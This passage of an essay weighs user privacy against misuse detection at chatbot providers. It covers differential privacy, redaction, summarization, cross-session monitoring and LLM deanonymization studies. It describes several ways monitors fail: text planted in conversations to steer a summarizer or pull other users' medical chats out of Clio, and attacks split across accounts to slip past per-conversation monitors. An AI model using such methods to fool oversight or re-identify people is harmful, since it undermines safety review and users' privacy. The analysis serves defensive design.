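These are minimums, and a real system could need far more, but a simple counter can come close to them. Suppose a provider has a classifier that never makes a mistake. The provider counts the accounts whose owners are planning an attack, adds random noise to the total and shows its analysts only the noisy total. The noise is a whole number, positive or negative, and for ε = 1 each step further from zero is 2.7 times less likely. The analysts raise a flag if the noisy total is 14 or more.

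| Accounts planning an attack | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 per million |
| 1 | 1.7 per million |
| 5 | 90 per million |
| 10 | 1.3% |
| 14 | 73% |
| 15 | 90% |

The counter nearly always works with 15 planners but is almost useless with one, even though the classifier behind it is perfect. The provider's software identifies the lone planner, but the noise hides that result from the analysts.

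### Why better engineering can't remove the limit

Finding a lone planner requires a result that changes a great deal when one person's data change, which differential privacy forbids. The same limit applies whether that person is planning a poisoning or has just asked about an HIV test, so a mechanism whose output let analysts find the person planning a poisoning would violate the guarantee that protects the person who asked about the test.

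A provider could raise ε until the limit disappears. At ε = 14, differential privacy would no longer prevent a safety analyst from finding one planner with one false alarm per million, but it would also no longer prevent an insurer from finding one diagnosis in the same output.

Researchers who build these tools accept this limit. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a Google system that turns conversations into private statistical tables, leaves out questions about individual records because such questions are "inherently less compatible with privacy". Liu and colleagues do suggest that summaries of chatbot use could help providers notice violations of their safety policies. That is reasonable for violations by many people, such as widespread use of a new jailbreak.

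The limit also applies only to people who see only the private output. It does not restrict a classifier that reads every prompt on the provider's servers, or an employee who opens the original conversation. A company can therefore publish differentially private statistics and still search for individuals in other ways. Users can't tell how much a company's use of differential privacy protects them without knowing which outputs it covers.

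### How Urania works

Like Clio, Urania groups conversations into clusters and gives the clusters titles, but it adds noise at every step that draws information about the group from individual conversations.

It summarizes each conversation in up to 20 words and makes embeddings as Clio does, but groups them with a differentially private version of k-means, which releases only the cluster centres. It keeps the list of which conversation belongs to which cluster inside the system, since publishing it would reveal individual records.

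Next, Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any cluster whose noisy size is too small. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a language model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent. Noise can push an empty cluster over the minimum size, and Urania then gives it random keywords, so an analyst who sees an alarming title can't be sure that anyone had such a conversation.

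In the last step, a language model writes the title and description from the keywords alone, without access to the conversations or their summaries. Urania's guarantee therefore doesn't depend on a model following instructions, as Clio's protections do.

The keyword list also needs protection, since a single unusual word could identify someone. In one of several methods Liu and colleagues tried, a language model proposes three to five keywords for each conversation, and the system keeps only the words whose noisy counts exceed a threshold. Their formula sets that threshold at 66 when ε = 1, δ is one in a million and each conversation has up to five keywords. A word that appears in only one conversation would pass about once in five million attempts. A language model then cuts the remaining words to about 200, with instructions to favour common and representative ones.

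Two hundred words have to cover everything people discuss with a chatbot. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The version without privacy protection filed this under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". If a word as common as "Russian" can be left out, the name of an obscure toxin probably will be too.

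### What the privacy costs

Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of a million chatbot conversations and compared it with a simplified imitation of Clio, because Anthropic had not released Clio's code. They treated the imitation's topics as correct and measured how many of them Urania kept.

| Setting | ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Share of topics kept |
|---|---|---|---|
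| No privacy | None | None | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 27% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 8% |

Cluster sizes and the keyword list each added another 1 to ε, so the total ranged from about 17 down to 5. Even the most private setting is loose by the standards of the theory, because at ε = 5 a single conversation can still make some outcome up to 148 times as likely.

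The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300 over the same range. Much of the damage came from the private clustering, which placed many centres far from any conversation. At the first step down, the number of clusters fell by only 11%, but topic coverage fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering systematically drops certain kinds of conversation. They couldn't tell which kinds, but small, unusual topics are the obvious candidates.

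Urania did well by another measure, in which a language model compared the two kinds of summary and preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. This is weak evidence of quality, because the same method of judging gave both systems an average below 1.4 out of 5 when it scored them separately. The researchers suspect that broad titles look comprehensive to a language model and that people would notice the missing detail.

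They also tested privacy by simulating an attack. They wrote 100 artificial conversations, one of them about a sensitive medical matter, and ran each system 200 times, including the medical conversation in half of the runs. The attacker guessed whether the medical conversation had been in the data based on how closely any published summary resembled it. The attack was scored by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for pure guessing and 1 for an attacker who always ranks the two cases correctly. It scored 0.58 against the Clio imitation and 0.53 against Urania.

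That gap is small. With 200 runs, each score has a sampling error of about 0.04, so chance could explain the difference. The attack was also simple, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They ran Urania with ε = 21, at which the formal guarantee allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of more than a billion. Any protection in this test therefore came from the noise and the coarse keywords rather than from the guarantee.

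A safety analyst who wants to know whether one person planning harm is in the data faces the same task as the attacker who wants to know about one patient. Neither system's summaries helped the attacker much in the experiment, which suggests they wouldn't help the analyst much either.

### Later tools and a study of image requests

Newer tools lose less quality, but the improvement doesn't extend to rare cases. In *CALLIOPE*, Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) found that Urania's quality collapses at small ε and replaced its clustering with a different procedure. Their system collects noisy keyword counts, drops the rare keywords, and asks a language model to propose topics from the rest. As ε shrinks, fewer keywords remain and the topics become more general. If none remain, the model proposes topics from its own knowledge, and the list can look plausible even though it contains no information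 from users.

Chen and colleagues use a similar idea on purpose. Because private discovery misses infrequent categories, SHIP uses a model to generate additional candidates. A provider could use this method to make sure its table had a row for chemical weapons. The number in that row would still be noisy, so a true count of one would look much the same as a count of zero.

Google has also applied Urania to its own users' conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses ...* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, November 2026) reports on 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people had asked for images. The researchers sorted these into roughly 800 clusters and dropped any with fewer than 50 conversations. They found, for instance, that nearly 80% of the conversations about social media trends involved pictures of people, and that Rembrandt was the artist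 users mentioned most. No researcher looked at an image or an individual prompt.

The total ε was at most 0.04, with δ = 0 and one conversation as the record, so one conversation could change the probability of any finding by at most about 4%. This guarantee is far stronger than the one in the original experiments. Random sampling helps make this possible, since a conversation outside the sample can't affect the result. By the formula for groups, an analyst with these statistics would need at least 343 related conversations to reach 90% detection with one false alarm per million.

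This does almost no harm to a study of Rembrandt and cartoon styles. But Tucker-Ray and colleagues could not check the labels by reading prompts, and they could not see whether a user came back with a second request. They also relied on text alone. A user can upload two pictures and write "make this look like this", and those words don't describe what the pictures show. Google has to use other means to find people who make abusive images.

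### Privacy only for people outside a target group

One response is to stop promising everyone the same protection. In *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search*, Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2016) divide a population into a *protected* group, whose members keep a form of differential privacy, and a *targeted* group, whose members do not. Their examples of targeted groups are terrorists and people infected during an epidemic.

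In their model, an agency holds a network of contacts, such as who phones whom. Each person's contacts are that person's private data. The agency can find out whether someone belongs to the targeted group only by investigating them, and it can carry out only a limited number of investigations. The definition applies the inequality given earlier only to pairs of networks that have the same targeted people and differ in the contacts of a single protected person. The output may reveal anything about the targeted people, but little about any protected person's contacts.

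The agency starts from one known target and investigates that person's contacts, then the contacts of every new target it confirms, until it has found the whole connected cell. This part needs no noise, because the agency releases only the names of confirmed targets, and it would reach the same names whatever order it searched in. To find a separate cell, the agency ranks the remaining people by how many contacts they share with known targets. A protected person who knows members of both cells could affect that ranking, so the algorithm adds noise to it to hide such links. If the algorithm finds *k* cells, the total privacy loss is (*k* − 1)ε, however many people the agency investigates.

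Kearns and colleagues tested this on networks of film actors and scientific co-authors, in which they marked artificial groups of targets. They report the *risk multiplier*, which is *e*^ε for the whole search and stayed below 2 in all their tests. When most targets belonged to one large cell, the private search found nearly as many as an ordinary search, with a risk multiplier of about 1.17. When the targets were scattered in small cells, both searches investigated mostly innocent people and found few targets. A lone planner is a cell of one, which is the least favourable case for the method.

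In the model, the investigation determines membership and is never wrong. For an AI provider, the investigation would be human review of an account, and reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer mistook an innocent novelist for a poisoner, the novelist would go on the list, and the guarantee would not protect her because it covers only people the investigation clears.

In the model, membership is also a fixed fact, separate from the private data. With a chatbot, the conversations are often the only evidence that a person is dangerous, so the private data determine who loses protection. Kearns and colleagues identify this case as an open question.

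The agency investigates many protected people, though it never publishes their names. Kearns and colleagues call these investigations *intrusion*, a term they take from the legal scholar Daniel Solove, and don't count them as a loss of the kind of privacy their theorem protects. Adding more noise to the ranking reveals less about protected people's contacts but can lead the agency to investigate more protected people. The guarantee assumes that nobody notices the investigations. If investigators interview a person's friends, the friends learn that something in the data pointed to that person.

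The guarantee does little to limit intrusion. In an extreme case, an agency could investigate the entire population, publish only the confirmed targets, and still satisfy the definition perfectly, with ε = 0, because its list wouldn't depend on anyone's contacts. A chatbot provider could also satisfy it perfectly by checking each account separately, having reviewers read every flagged account, and reporting only people whom an infallible review confirms as dangerous. No harmless user's conversations would affect the list, even if reviewers had read a million of them. Because a provider can meet the formal guarantee this easily, users need separate limits on how many people the reviewers may read about, and some remedy when the reviewers are wrong.

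### Answers that only the user sees

The other way around the limit depends on who receives the result. A chatbot's answer must depend heavily on the user's own prompt to be useful, and nobody regards this as violating that user's privacy. *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2012) introduced *joint differential privacy*, which allows such outputs.

Their problem was a service that collects information from many people and recommends an action to each, such as a route through traffic. A good route reveals where the driver is going, so the full list of recommendations can't be differentially private. But each driver sees only one route. The definition therefore looks at what everyone *else* receives. Write *M*(*D*)₋ᵢ for all the outputs except the one that goes to person *i*. For any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in that person's data, and any set *S*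 of possible outputs to the others,

$$\Pr[M(D)_{-i} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')_{-i} \in S] + \delta$$

Person *i*'s own output can depend on that person's data in any way. The guarantee holds even if all the other users pool their outputs, as long as person *i* keeps their own output private.

*Private Matchings and Allocations* (Hsu, Huang and colleagues, 2013) shows how much this changes. It considers people who each want one of several goods, such as treatments for different diseases. Under ordinary differential privacy, no method can give most people what they want, because the full allocation would reveal most people's wishes to anyone who saw it. But a nearly ideal allocation is possible if each person learns only what they will receive and there are enough copies of each good.

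One recommended design is the *billboard model*. The system posts one differentially private message for everyone, such as a list of prices, and each person's result follows from that message and their own data. *Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games* (2014) includes the general result that any system of this form satisfies joint differential privacy.

A refusal fits the pattern closely. The provider fixes a classifier in advance, the classifier reads one user's prompt, and the model refuses to answer that user, without changing anyone else's output. The classifier could catch every request for a nerve agent and the privacy loss toward other users would still be zero, so the ceiling of 2.7 per million doesn't apply. The same is true of a warning, a suggestion to call a crisis line, or a switch to a less capable model. But if the provider trained the classifier on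 users' conversations, its behaviour toward one user could reveal something about another, and the training would need its own privacy guarantee.

A provider can use the noisy counter described earlier to count refusals. Its staff could then learn that refusals about a particular toxin had risen across hundreds of accounts, and improve the safeguards, without learning who had asked.

A response that only the user sees, such as a refusal, has limited effect, however. The user can rephrase the request, turn to another model or carry on without help, and nobody warns the intended victim. To prevent that, someone else has to learn about the user. The limit applies again as soon as a reviewer sees a flag, because the reviewer is a third party too. A referral to the police is useful only if it depends strongly on one person's conversations, so no provider can make referrals at a worthwhile detection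 rate and also keep them within a meaningful ε. A provider can keep the guarantee for its published statistics and tell users plainly that it doesn't cover reviews and referrals.

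## Removing names and summarizing before anyone reads

A reviewer can't judge one person's conversation from noisy totals, but may not need the full text with a name on it. A provider can apply two filters before the reviewer sees a conversation. *Redaction* removes names and other identifying details, and *summarization* uses a language model to replace the conversation with a short description. The automated checks can still read the original first, so neither filter has to lower their detection rate. But the reviewer may no longer be able to tell a dangerous conversation from a harmless one.

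### What redaction takes out

Simple redaction tools look for fixed patterns, such as the digits of a phone number. Newer ones use a language model that takes context into account. OpenAI has released a small model of this kind, Privacy Filter, which anyone can run on their own computer, and OpenAI uses a version of it internally. Privacy Filter masks eight categories: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

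On a standard benchmark, OpenAI's Privacy Filter found 98% of the personal details, and 94% of what it masked really was personal. Misses are still likely to add up in long conversations. If a conversation contains 20 personal details and the tool has a 2% chance of missing each one, at least one will get through about a third of the time. Accuracy also depends on the kind of text. In a test on specialized material, the tool's combined accuracy score was 54% before OpenAI trained it on similar examples and 96% afterwards. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool".

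Some of the eight categories can also contain evidence of misuse. In OpenAI's demonstration, the tool masks the date of a product launch in a business email, and it could mask the date of a planned attack in the same way. A password in a conversation about hacking might belong to the user or to a victim, and a reviewer who sees only a placeholder can't tell which.

### One conversation in four versions

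The table follows an invented message through redaction, a one-line summary and a cluster label.

| Version | What the reviewer sees | What this step removes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Third time I've asked this week. Will one shop sell me 40 boxes of rat poison? I need them by 12 June, when Daniel Marsh is catering a wedding at Mill Street Hall. | Nothing |
| Redacted | Third time I've asked this week. Will one shop sell me 40 boxes of rat poison? I need them by (date), when (name) is catering a wedding at (address). | The date, and who and where the target is |
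| One-line summary | The user asks how much rat poison a shop will sell to one customer. | The quantity, the deadline, the wedding and the repeated requests |
| Cluster label | Buying pest control products | The individual request |

The original could be innocent, since the hall may have rats. But 40 boxes, a deadline and a wedding caterer together would make most reviewers look further. The redacted version would probably worry them just as much, but they couldn't warn Marsh or tell whether the wedding was tomorrow or next year. A filter could preserve the urgency by replacing the date with "within a week".

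The one-line summary does far more damage, because it makes the user look like someone with an ordinary mouse problem. Its length is only partly the cause. For example, "The user has asked three times about buying 40 boxes of rat poison before a wedding with a named caterer" identifies nobody and is exactly 20 words long, the limit in Google's Urania. Whether a summary keeps the decisive details depends largely on the instructions for writing it.

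Persistence is harder to capture in a summary, because few people mention that they have asked before. If this user had asked in three separate conversations, even a perfect summary of each one would have shown only a single request.

### Summaries of one user's summaries

Anthropic faced a version of this problem in October 2024, when it released a feature that lets Claude operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Someone who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or running a *click farm*, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and a single click looks the same in both cases. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes the company's response, which it runs alongside its ordinary classifiers.

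The system first summarizes each interaction, meaning one prompt and the model's response. An interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots, while its summary has a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user wanted, what happened in the real world as a result, and details such as the language.

In the next step, a model reads these summaries, usually for a single user, and writes a report on that user's overall activity. The summaries are short enough that it can read hundreds at once. The report breaks the activity down by type, analyzes possible harms and cites representative interactions. The model's instructions define several tiers of harm, with examples, and the tier it assigns determines whether a person sees the report. The instructions also require the model to flag plainly harmful activity they don't list, which is how the system flagged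 attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives.

A reviewer on Anthropic's Safeguards team reads the report first. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer opens the interactions it cites and a random sample of the user's other interactions. The sample is useful because the report might cite only the worst of what the user did.

Staff tested the first step by comparing summaries with the original interactions, some from real users and some from colleagues trying to misuse the system. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. Both figures include summaries that raters called only "mostly" accurate or complete.

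These results are good, but they are averages over a varied sample. A dangerous user has reasons to be vague that most people don't have, so summaries of dangerous conversations may leave out something important more than 2% of the time.

The reports on whole users are harder to check. Sumers and colleagues call them highly reliable, but their reviewers opened the underlying interactions only when a report already suggested a violation. That procedure can show that reports suggesting a violation are usually right, but not how often the other reports miss one, which matters most for finding the rare user who is planning harm.

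The system was meant to find spam, fraud and harms that nobody had predicted. Apart from known testers, the worst behaviour it had found by early 2025 was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. The explosives flag is encouraging, but it is one example. Anthropic was then extending the method to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which would be a more relevant test.

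### How a summary goes wrong

The most obvious error in summarizing is leaving something out. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but its clustering tool gives each conversation only one description. If a user spends an hour on a cover letter and two minutes on a threat, the conversation could be grouped under job applications.

Summarizers also add false information, especially when a question presupposes an answer. If researchers ask a model to name the problem in every conversation, it will name one even where none exists. In a made-up example from Anthropic, a model is asked about users' attitudes to running. It might infer that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is a stationary activity.

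When a summary concerns harm, the details the model invents tend to make the user look bad. Anthropic says its cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", and ordinary legal guidance can become "uncredentialed legal advice". This bias helps catch danger, but it also sends more innocent people's conversations to a reviewer. The tool's published accuracy figures cover its descriptions of a conversation's topic. The original study did not validate the tool's judgments of users' emotional states, and judging whether someone means what they say is probably at least as difficult.

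Summarizing can make a joke look like a threat, or hide a real threat written in code words. A man who writes that he will kill his brother for eating the last slice of pizza may get a summary about threats to a relative. Someone who calls a weapon "the birthday cake" may get a summary about baking. The second error is harder to correct because the summary also leaves out the odd details that would have made a human reader suspicious, such as a cake that has to get past a metal detector.

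Finally, a conversation can contain text addressed to the summarizer. A language model receives its instructions and the conversation as one stream of text, and it sometimes follows instructions in the conversation instead of its own. A user could exploit this to make a dangerous conversation look harmless in the summary, which is why Sumers and colleagues don't publish their exact prompt. Running a separate classifier on the original text helps, and so does treating any attempt to instruct the summarizer as suspicious.

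The same weakness can expose other users. Annamalai and colleagues planted misleading conversations in a local copy of Clio to extract the contents of artificial medical chats. An attacker who knew a person's age, sex and one symptom could extract their medical history in up to 65% of cases, and was almost never wrong when confident. The automated privacy auditor missed major leaks. The attack worked on fewer chats as the dataset grew.

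Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but considers the attack impractical against its real system. It argues that an outsider wouldn't know when the company was sampling conversations or what its researchers were asking, and that most of the planted text would never enter the sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could have that information. Anthropic's defence seems reasonable for now, but it depends on secrecy and scale, and the models themselves are still easy to mislead.

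These errors are also hard to notice. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that people can't easily see that a category is misleading when nobody can read the underlying conversations. Anthropic's partners first tested their questions on public chats, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Anthropic withheld all of Oxford's results for one question because it suspected that the wording had misled the model. Preventing people from comparing summaries with the original conversations protects privacy, but it also makes mistakes more likely to remain uncorrected.

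### Private strings in published summaries

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measures one way summaries leak. The test uses 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics. Most contain a *canary*, which is a made-up email address, phone number, street address or unusual phrase that a program can search for later. An algorithm sorts the conversations into clusters, and a canary that appears word for word in a cluster's published summary counts as a leak.

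| | No protection | Minimum size and redaction |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters published | 54 | 32 |
| Canaries in those clusters | 1,835 | 1,699 |
| Canaries that leaked | 51 | 0 |
| Clusters with a canary that leaked at least one | 50 of 52 | 0 of 32 |

The unprotected summaries leaked canaries in 96% of the clusters that contained any, but exposed fewer than 3% of all the canaries. Each summary quoted a few conversations as examples, so nearly every summary exposed someone, while most people's details stayed hidden. A company that reported only the 3% would make the problem look much smaller than it is.

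The leak rate is high because of the quoting. No language model paraphrased anything in this test, so the result doesn't apply to tools such as Clio, whose models write descriptions instead of quoting. It is still a good argument against putting sample messages in a report.

The protected version published only clusters of at least 25 conversations and masked anything that looked like an email address, phone number, postcode or canary. It leaked nothing, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the filter was built to match the format of the text it had to catch. Mehta also applied both protections at once, so the test can't show how much each contributed. And since only exact matches count, a summary that described "the only vet in a small island town" would not count as a leak.

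The minimum cluster size removed 22 of the 54 clusters (41%), which held only about 7% of the canaries. For a privacy officer this is a precaution with little downside, but a safety analyst loses those topics, including the least common ones.

### Finding people without their names

The island vet is easy to identify because a description can identify someone as well as a name can. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, in which its AI had asked professionals how they use AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took the 24 interviews in which scientists seemed to discuss published work and had a language model search the web for it. The model found the publications for six of them. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Some of the publications were dissertations, which have a single author, so the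 match identified the interviewee.

Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That is a fair answer about consent, but in giving it Anthropic also conceded that this kind of redaction doesn't make people anonymous.

Summarizing text and removing names doesn't necessarily keep the writer anonymous. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarized each person's posts and removed names, usernames and links. A second model, using the summary and a web search, correctly identified 226 of them, or 67%, at $1 to $4 each. It named the wrong person 25 times. These users had never tried to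 hide their identities, so the rate for people who do would be lower.

It is less clear how often this works on ordinary people. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews and could verify matches for only 43, or 3.4%. They then wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. The best models named 47% to 48% of these people, and three models named 15% to 28% without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training. The Reddit figures describe people with a public profile, and 3.4% is a better guide for everyone else. But 3.4% of a million conversations is 34,000, and someone who uses a chatbot for months reveals more than they would in one interview.

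Standard redaction did little to prevent identification. Wen and Li took 143 of the interviews in which at least one model had identified the interviewee and masked names, places and similar details. The average success rate fell from 75% to 62%, and at least one model could still identify 85% of the people. Removing the specific phrases that had revealed people's identities lowered the average to 35%, while changing less than 3% of the text.

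More thorough rewriting protects people better but loses content. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) compared several methods on 53 of the real interviews that models had traced to a person or a small group. They measured how much content survived by counting how many links between a person's background and answers a reader could still recover. The ranges cover three attacking models and, for the targeted method, several versions.

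| Method | People still identified, of 53 | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and similar details | 26 to 40 | 96% |
| Repeated rewriting to hide standard traits, such as age and job | 10 to 12 | 66% |
| Rewriting aimed at each person's own identifying details | 0 to 7 | 72% to 76% |
| Differentially private rewriting, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

The targeted method in the third row is the best compromise for research on how people use AI. It is less suitable for safety review, because the missing quarter is likely to include the unusual details that distinguish a plan from idle curiosity. The strictest differentially private version protects everyone but makes the interview unusable.

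### Contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI relies on redaction when it has people read user conversations on a large scale. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the technology site 404 Media based on leaked documents, reported that the company was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts and rate the replies. The contractors sometimes see whole conversations. Part of their work is to make ChatGPT less flattering and less likely to present itself as human.

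The contractors don't see usernames. OpenAI tries to remove personal information before they start, but it acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. One person who works with the prompts doubted that users imagine "some contractor somewhere" analyzing their conversations.

Redaction works fairly well when contractors are rating replies. A contractor who rates a reply about divorce doesn't need to know who is divorcing, and removing the username prevents casual recognition. But redaction won't stop a curious contractor from searching online for details that identify the user, and it doesn't make the conversation less intimate. Contracts and monitoring have to address those risks.

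The arrangement would be a poor way to find dangerous users, since these readers see whatever OpenAI selects for quality ratings, without the usernames.

### Summary first, full text on stated grounds

A safety team can combine the two approaches by giving reviewers a redacted summary and letting them open the full text only if they give a reason in writing. The reviewers described by Sumers and colleagues already work in roughly this order.

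In the earlier illustration, two independent checks left reviewers with 90 dangerous conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones. If reading summaries first led reviewers to dismiss 90% of the harmless conversations and, wrongly, 10% of the dangerous ones, they would open about 100 harmless conversations and 81 dangerous ones. The full text of about 900 harmless conversations would stay private, but nine dangerous conversations would be missed. These rates are invented, but the tradeoff is probably worthwhile only if the number of missed dangerous conversations can be kept small.

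To improve the summary, the summarizer could add a short form to its free description, recording whether there is a specific target, a deadline, an unusual quantity, an attempt to obtain materials, or a repeated request. The form needn't contain the target's name or the exact date. In the rat poison example, the reviewer would see four of the five boxes ticked, or all five if the shopping counts as an attempt to obtain materials. Each box needs a clear "no" option, because a model that has to find something will do so even when nothing is there. The ticked boxes can then serve as the stated grounds for review, and the reviewer can open the relevant messages before the rest of the account.

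If the team opened a random 5% of the 909 conversations it had dismissed, it would read about 45 more innocent ones and have only a 37% chance of finding even one of the nine it missed. The team would learn more about the miss rate, without exposing any users, by using test conversations that staff write with known answers.

How much privacy a user gains from summarizing depends on what the summary contains. A novelist gains a lot if the reviewer sees only "the user is drafting a murder scene" instead of the draft. Someone who asked whether an employer could find out about an HIV test gains very little, because even a one-line summary would reveal the test. If the account name is attached, the reviewer also learns who asked. Sumers and colleagues put their summaries under the same access controls as the original text, and other providers should do the same.

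When a security student's summary looks alarming, summarizing first only delays a reviewer from reading the full text by a few minutes. That reading is hard to avoid, because without the text the reviewer would have to clear or ban the student based on a model's summary alone. Staged disclosure, where reviewers see a summary before the full text, therefore keeps most of the benefits of both privacy and detection for people whose summaries show they are innocent, but much less for people who look guilty at first. Reviewers need the full text to clear those people, so the provider has to keep it at least until someone has checked.

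## Keeping records and linking them across sessions and accounts

Stored text can help a reviewer clear someone after a flag, and it is also needed to detect some misuse in the first place. Some harmful work doesn't show in any single request, so a check can flag it only if the provider has kept the earlier requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might ask both questions in an ordinary week. A check that scores each conversation and then discards it can't connect the two questions.

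### Harm that exists only in combination

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* defines the difference formally. Let *c*ᵢ be the content of message *i*, let *t* be the number of messages so far, and let *H* be the set of harms the provider wants to prevent. The symbol ⊨ can be read as "amounts to". In the easy case, a single message amounts to a harm:

$$\exists\, i \le t,\ \exists\, h \in H:\quad c_i \models h$$

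In the hard case, no single message does, but some set *I* of messages does when taken together:

$$\exists\, I \subseteq \{1,\dots,t\},\ \exists\, h \in H:\quad \bigcup_{i \in I} c_i \models h$$

A history of 40 messages contains about 1.1 trillion possible combinations of messages, so no monitor can test them one at a time. It has to read the history as a whole or keep a record that grows with each message. When the model acts on the user's behalf instead of just answering, the monitor may be able to detect misuse earlier, because the model often does something harmful in itself, such as taking a password, several steps before the larger harm is complete.

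Requests combine in the same way as the successive checks in the first section. One that is *L* times as likely to come from a dangerous user as from a harmless one multiplies the odds that the user is dangerous by that ratio:

$$\text{odds after } n \text{ requests} = \text{odds before} \times L_1 \times L_2 \times \dots \times L_n$$

Suppose one user in ten million is dangerous and makes 15 requests, each with a ratio of 3. These numbers are invented, and a ratio of 3 is weak evidence.

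| Requests the system can combine | Odds that the user is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 3.3 million |
| 5 | 1 to 41,000 |
| 10 | 1 to 170 |
| 15 | 1.4 to 1 |

A *retention window* is the time a provider keeps prompts and responses before deleting them. If the 15 requests come at even intervals over 90 days, a 30-day window holds about five of them at any time, and the odds never rise above about 1 to 41,000. With no retention, the odds stay at 1 to 3.3 million.

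The table is too optimistic because the requests aren't independent evidence, just as two checks in a row aren't. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems, may make all 15 requests every month. Once the first few have revealed her job, the rest add almost no evidence about whether she is dangerous.

Lowering the threshold of the single-conversation check is a poor alternative to linking sessions. *CSTM-Bench*, the test set in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), spreads 109 harmful messages over about 1,100 sessions, of which about 1,000 contain no part of an attack. A check sensitive enough to flag a mild fragment of an attack will also raise false alarms among those 1,000.

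### What a system can keep

A provider doesn't need to keep everything. *Magnet* (2026), a paper on misuse spread over several sessions, compares three designs. The first judges each session alone. The second keeps the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history and gives them to a language model. The third, Magnet itself, keeps no messages.

Magnet uses a fixed list of capabilities. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's answers and marks each capability 1 if the answers demonstrated it and 0 if they didn't. The system combines these marks with those from earlier sessions, and a capability marked 1 in any session stays 1. If a user gets a login form in one session and code for sending email in another, the record shows both, which together could make a phishing site. Because the language model doesn't read the user's messages, a false story about why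 the user wants the code has less influence on the record.

The record also never shrinks. After a year of working with an assistant, a web developer will probably have login forms, email code and much else marked in her record, and the marks won't show whether she built them for one project or ten.

The table compares these records with others that a provider could keep.

| What the provider keeps | What it reveals about a user | What it can help find | Main weakness |
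|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Everything the user wrote | Slow plans, including kinds nobody predicted | Exposes every innocent user |
| The most suspicious messages | The most alarming passages, without their context | Repeated or escalating requests | Mild fragments may not make the list |
| Embeddings | The subject, and sometimes the wording | Similar requests from different accounts | Steps of one plan may not resemble each other |
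| A list of capabilities | What kinds of things the model made | Parts that fit together | Busy harmless users collect them too |
| A running risk score | How suspicious the user has looked | Evidence that builds up over months | Nobody can check it |
| Account metadata | When, how much and from where the person used the service | Automation, stolen keys, linked accounts | Says little about a quiet user's plans |

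Text can sometimes be recovered from its embedding, even though the embedding looks like meaningless numbers to a person. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token texts word for word from their embeddings. A provider should therefore guard embeddings about as closely as text.

A running score reveals the least about what a person wrote. A provider could delete conversations after 30 days and keep only the product of the ratios, which would restore the 1.4 to 1 in the last row of the earlier table. But by the time the score crossed the threshold, ten of the 15 requests would be gone. The score would be a reason to investigate but a poor reason to ban anyone, because a reviewer could not tell a poisoner from a toxicologist with a heavy workload, and the user could not contest a score whose basis had been deleted.

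### A monitor that compares accounts

Records of a single user can miss an attacker who divides work among several accounts, because no one account's history contains enough evidence to reveal the misuse. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built such an attack to test a defence. A coordinating program divided hard computer-security exercises among several agents, none of which received the whole task. At modest false alarm rates, an ordinary monitor that judges one context at a time caught about a fifth of these attacks, but it caught essentially all attacks that split the work inside a single conversation.

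Their defence keeps *state*, meaning information from earlier requests that affects how the system treats the next one. It works in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The system makes an embedding of the request and compares it with the centres of existing clusters, which hold related requests from all accounts. If none is close enough, it starts a new cluster.
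3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious earlier requests.
4. If the new request scores high, or enough moderately suspicious requests have gathered in its cluster, a second language model reads the new request together with the stored ones and decides whether to refuse it.

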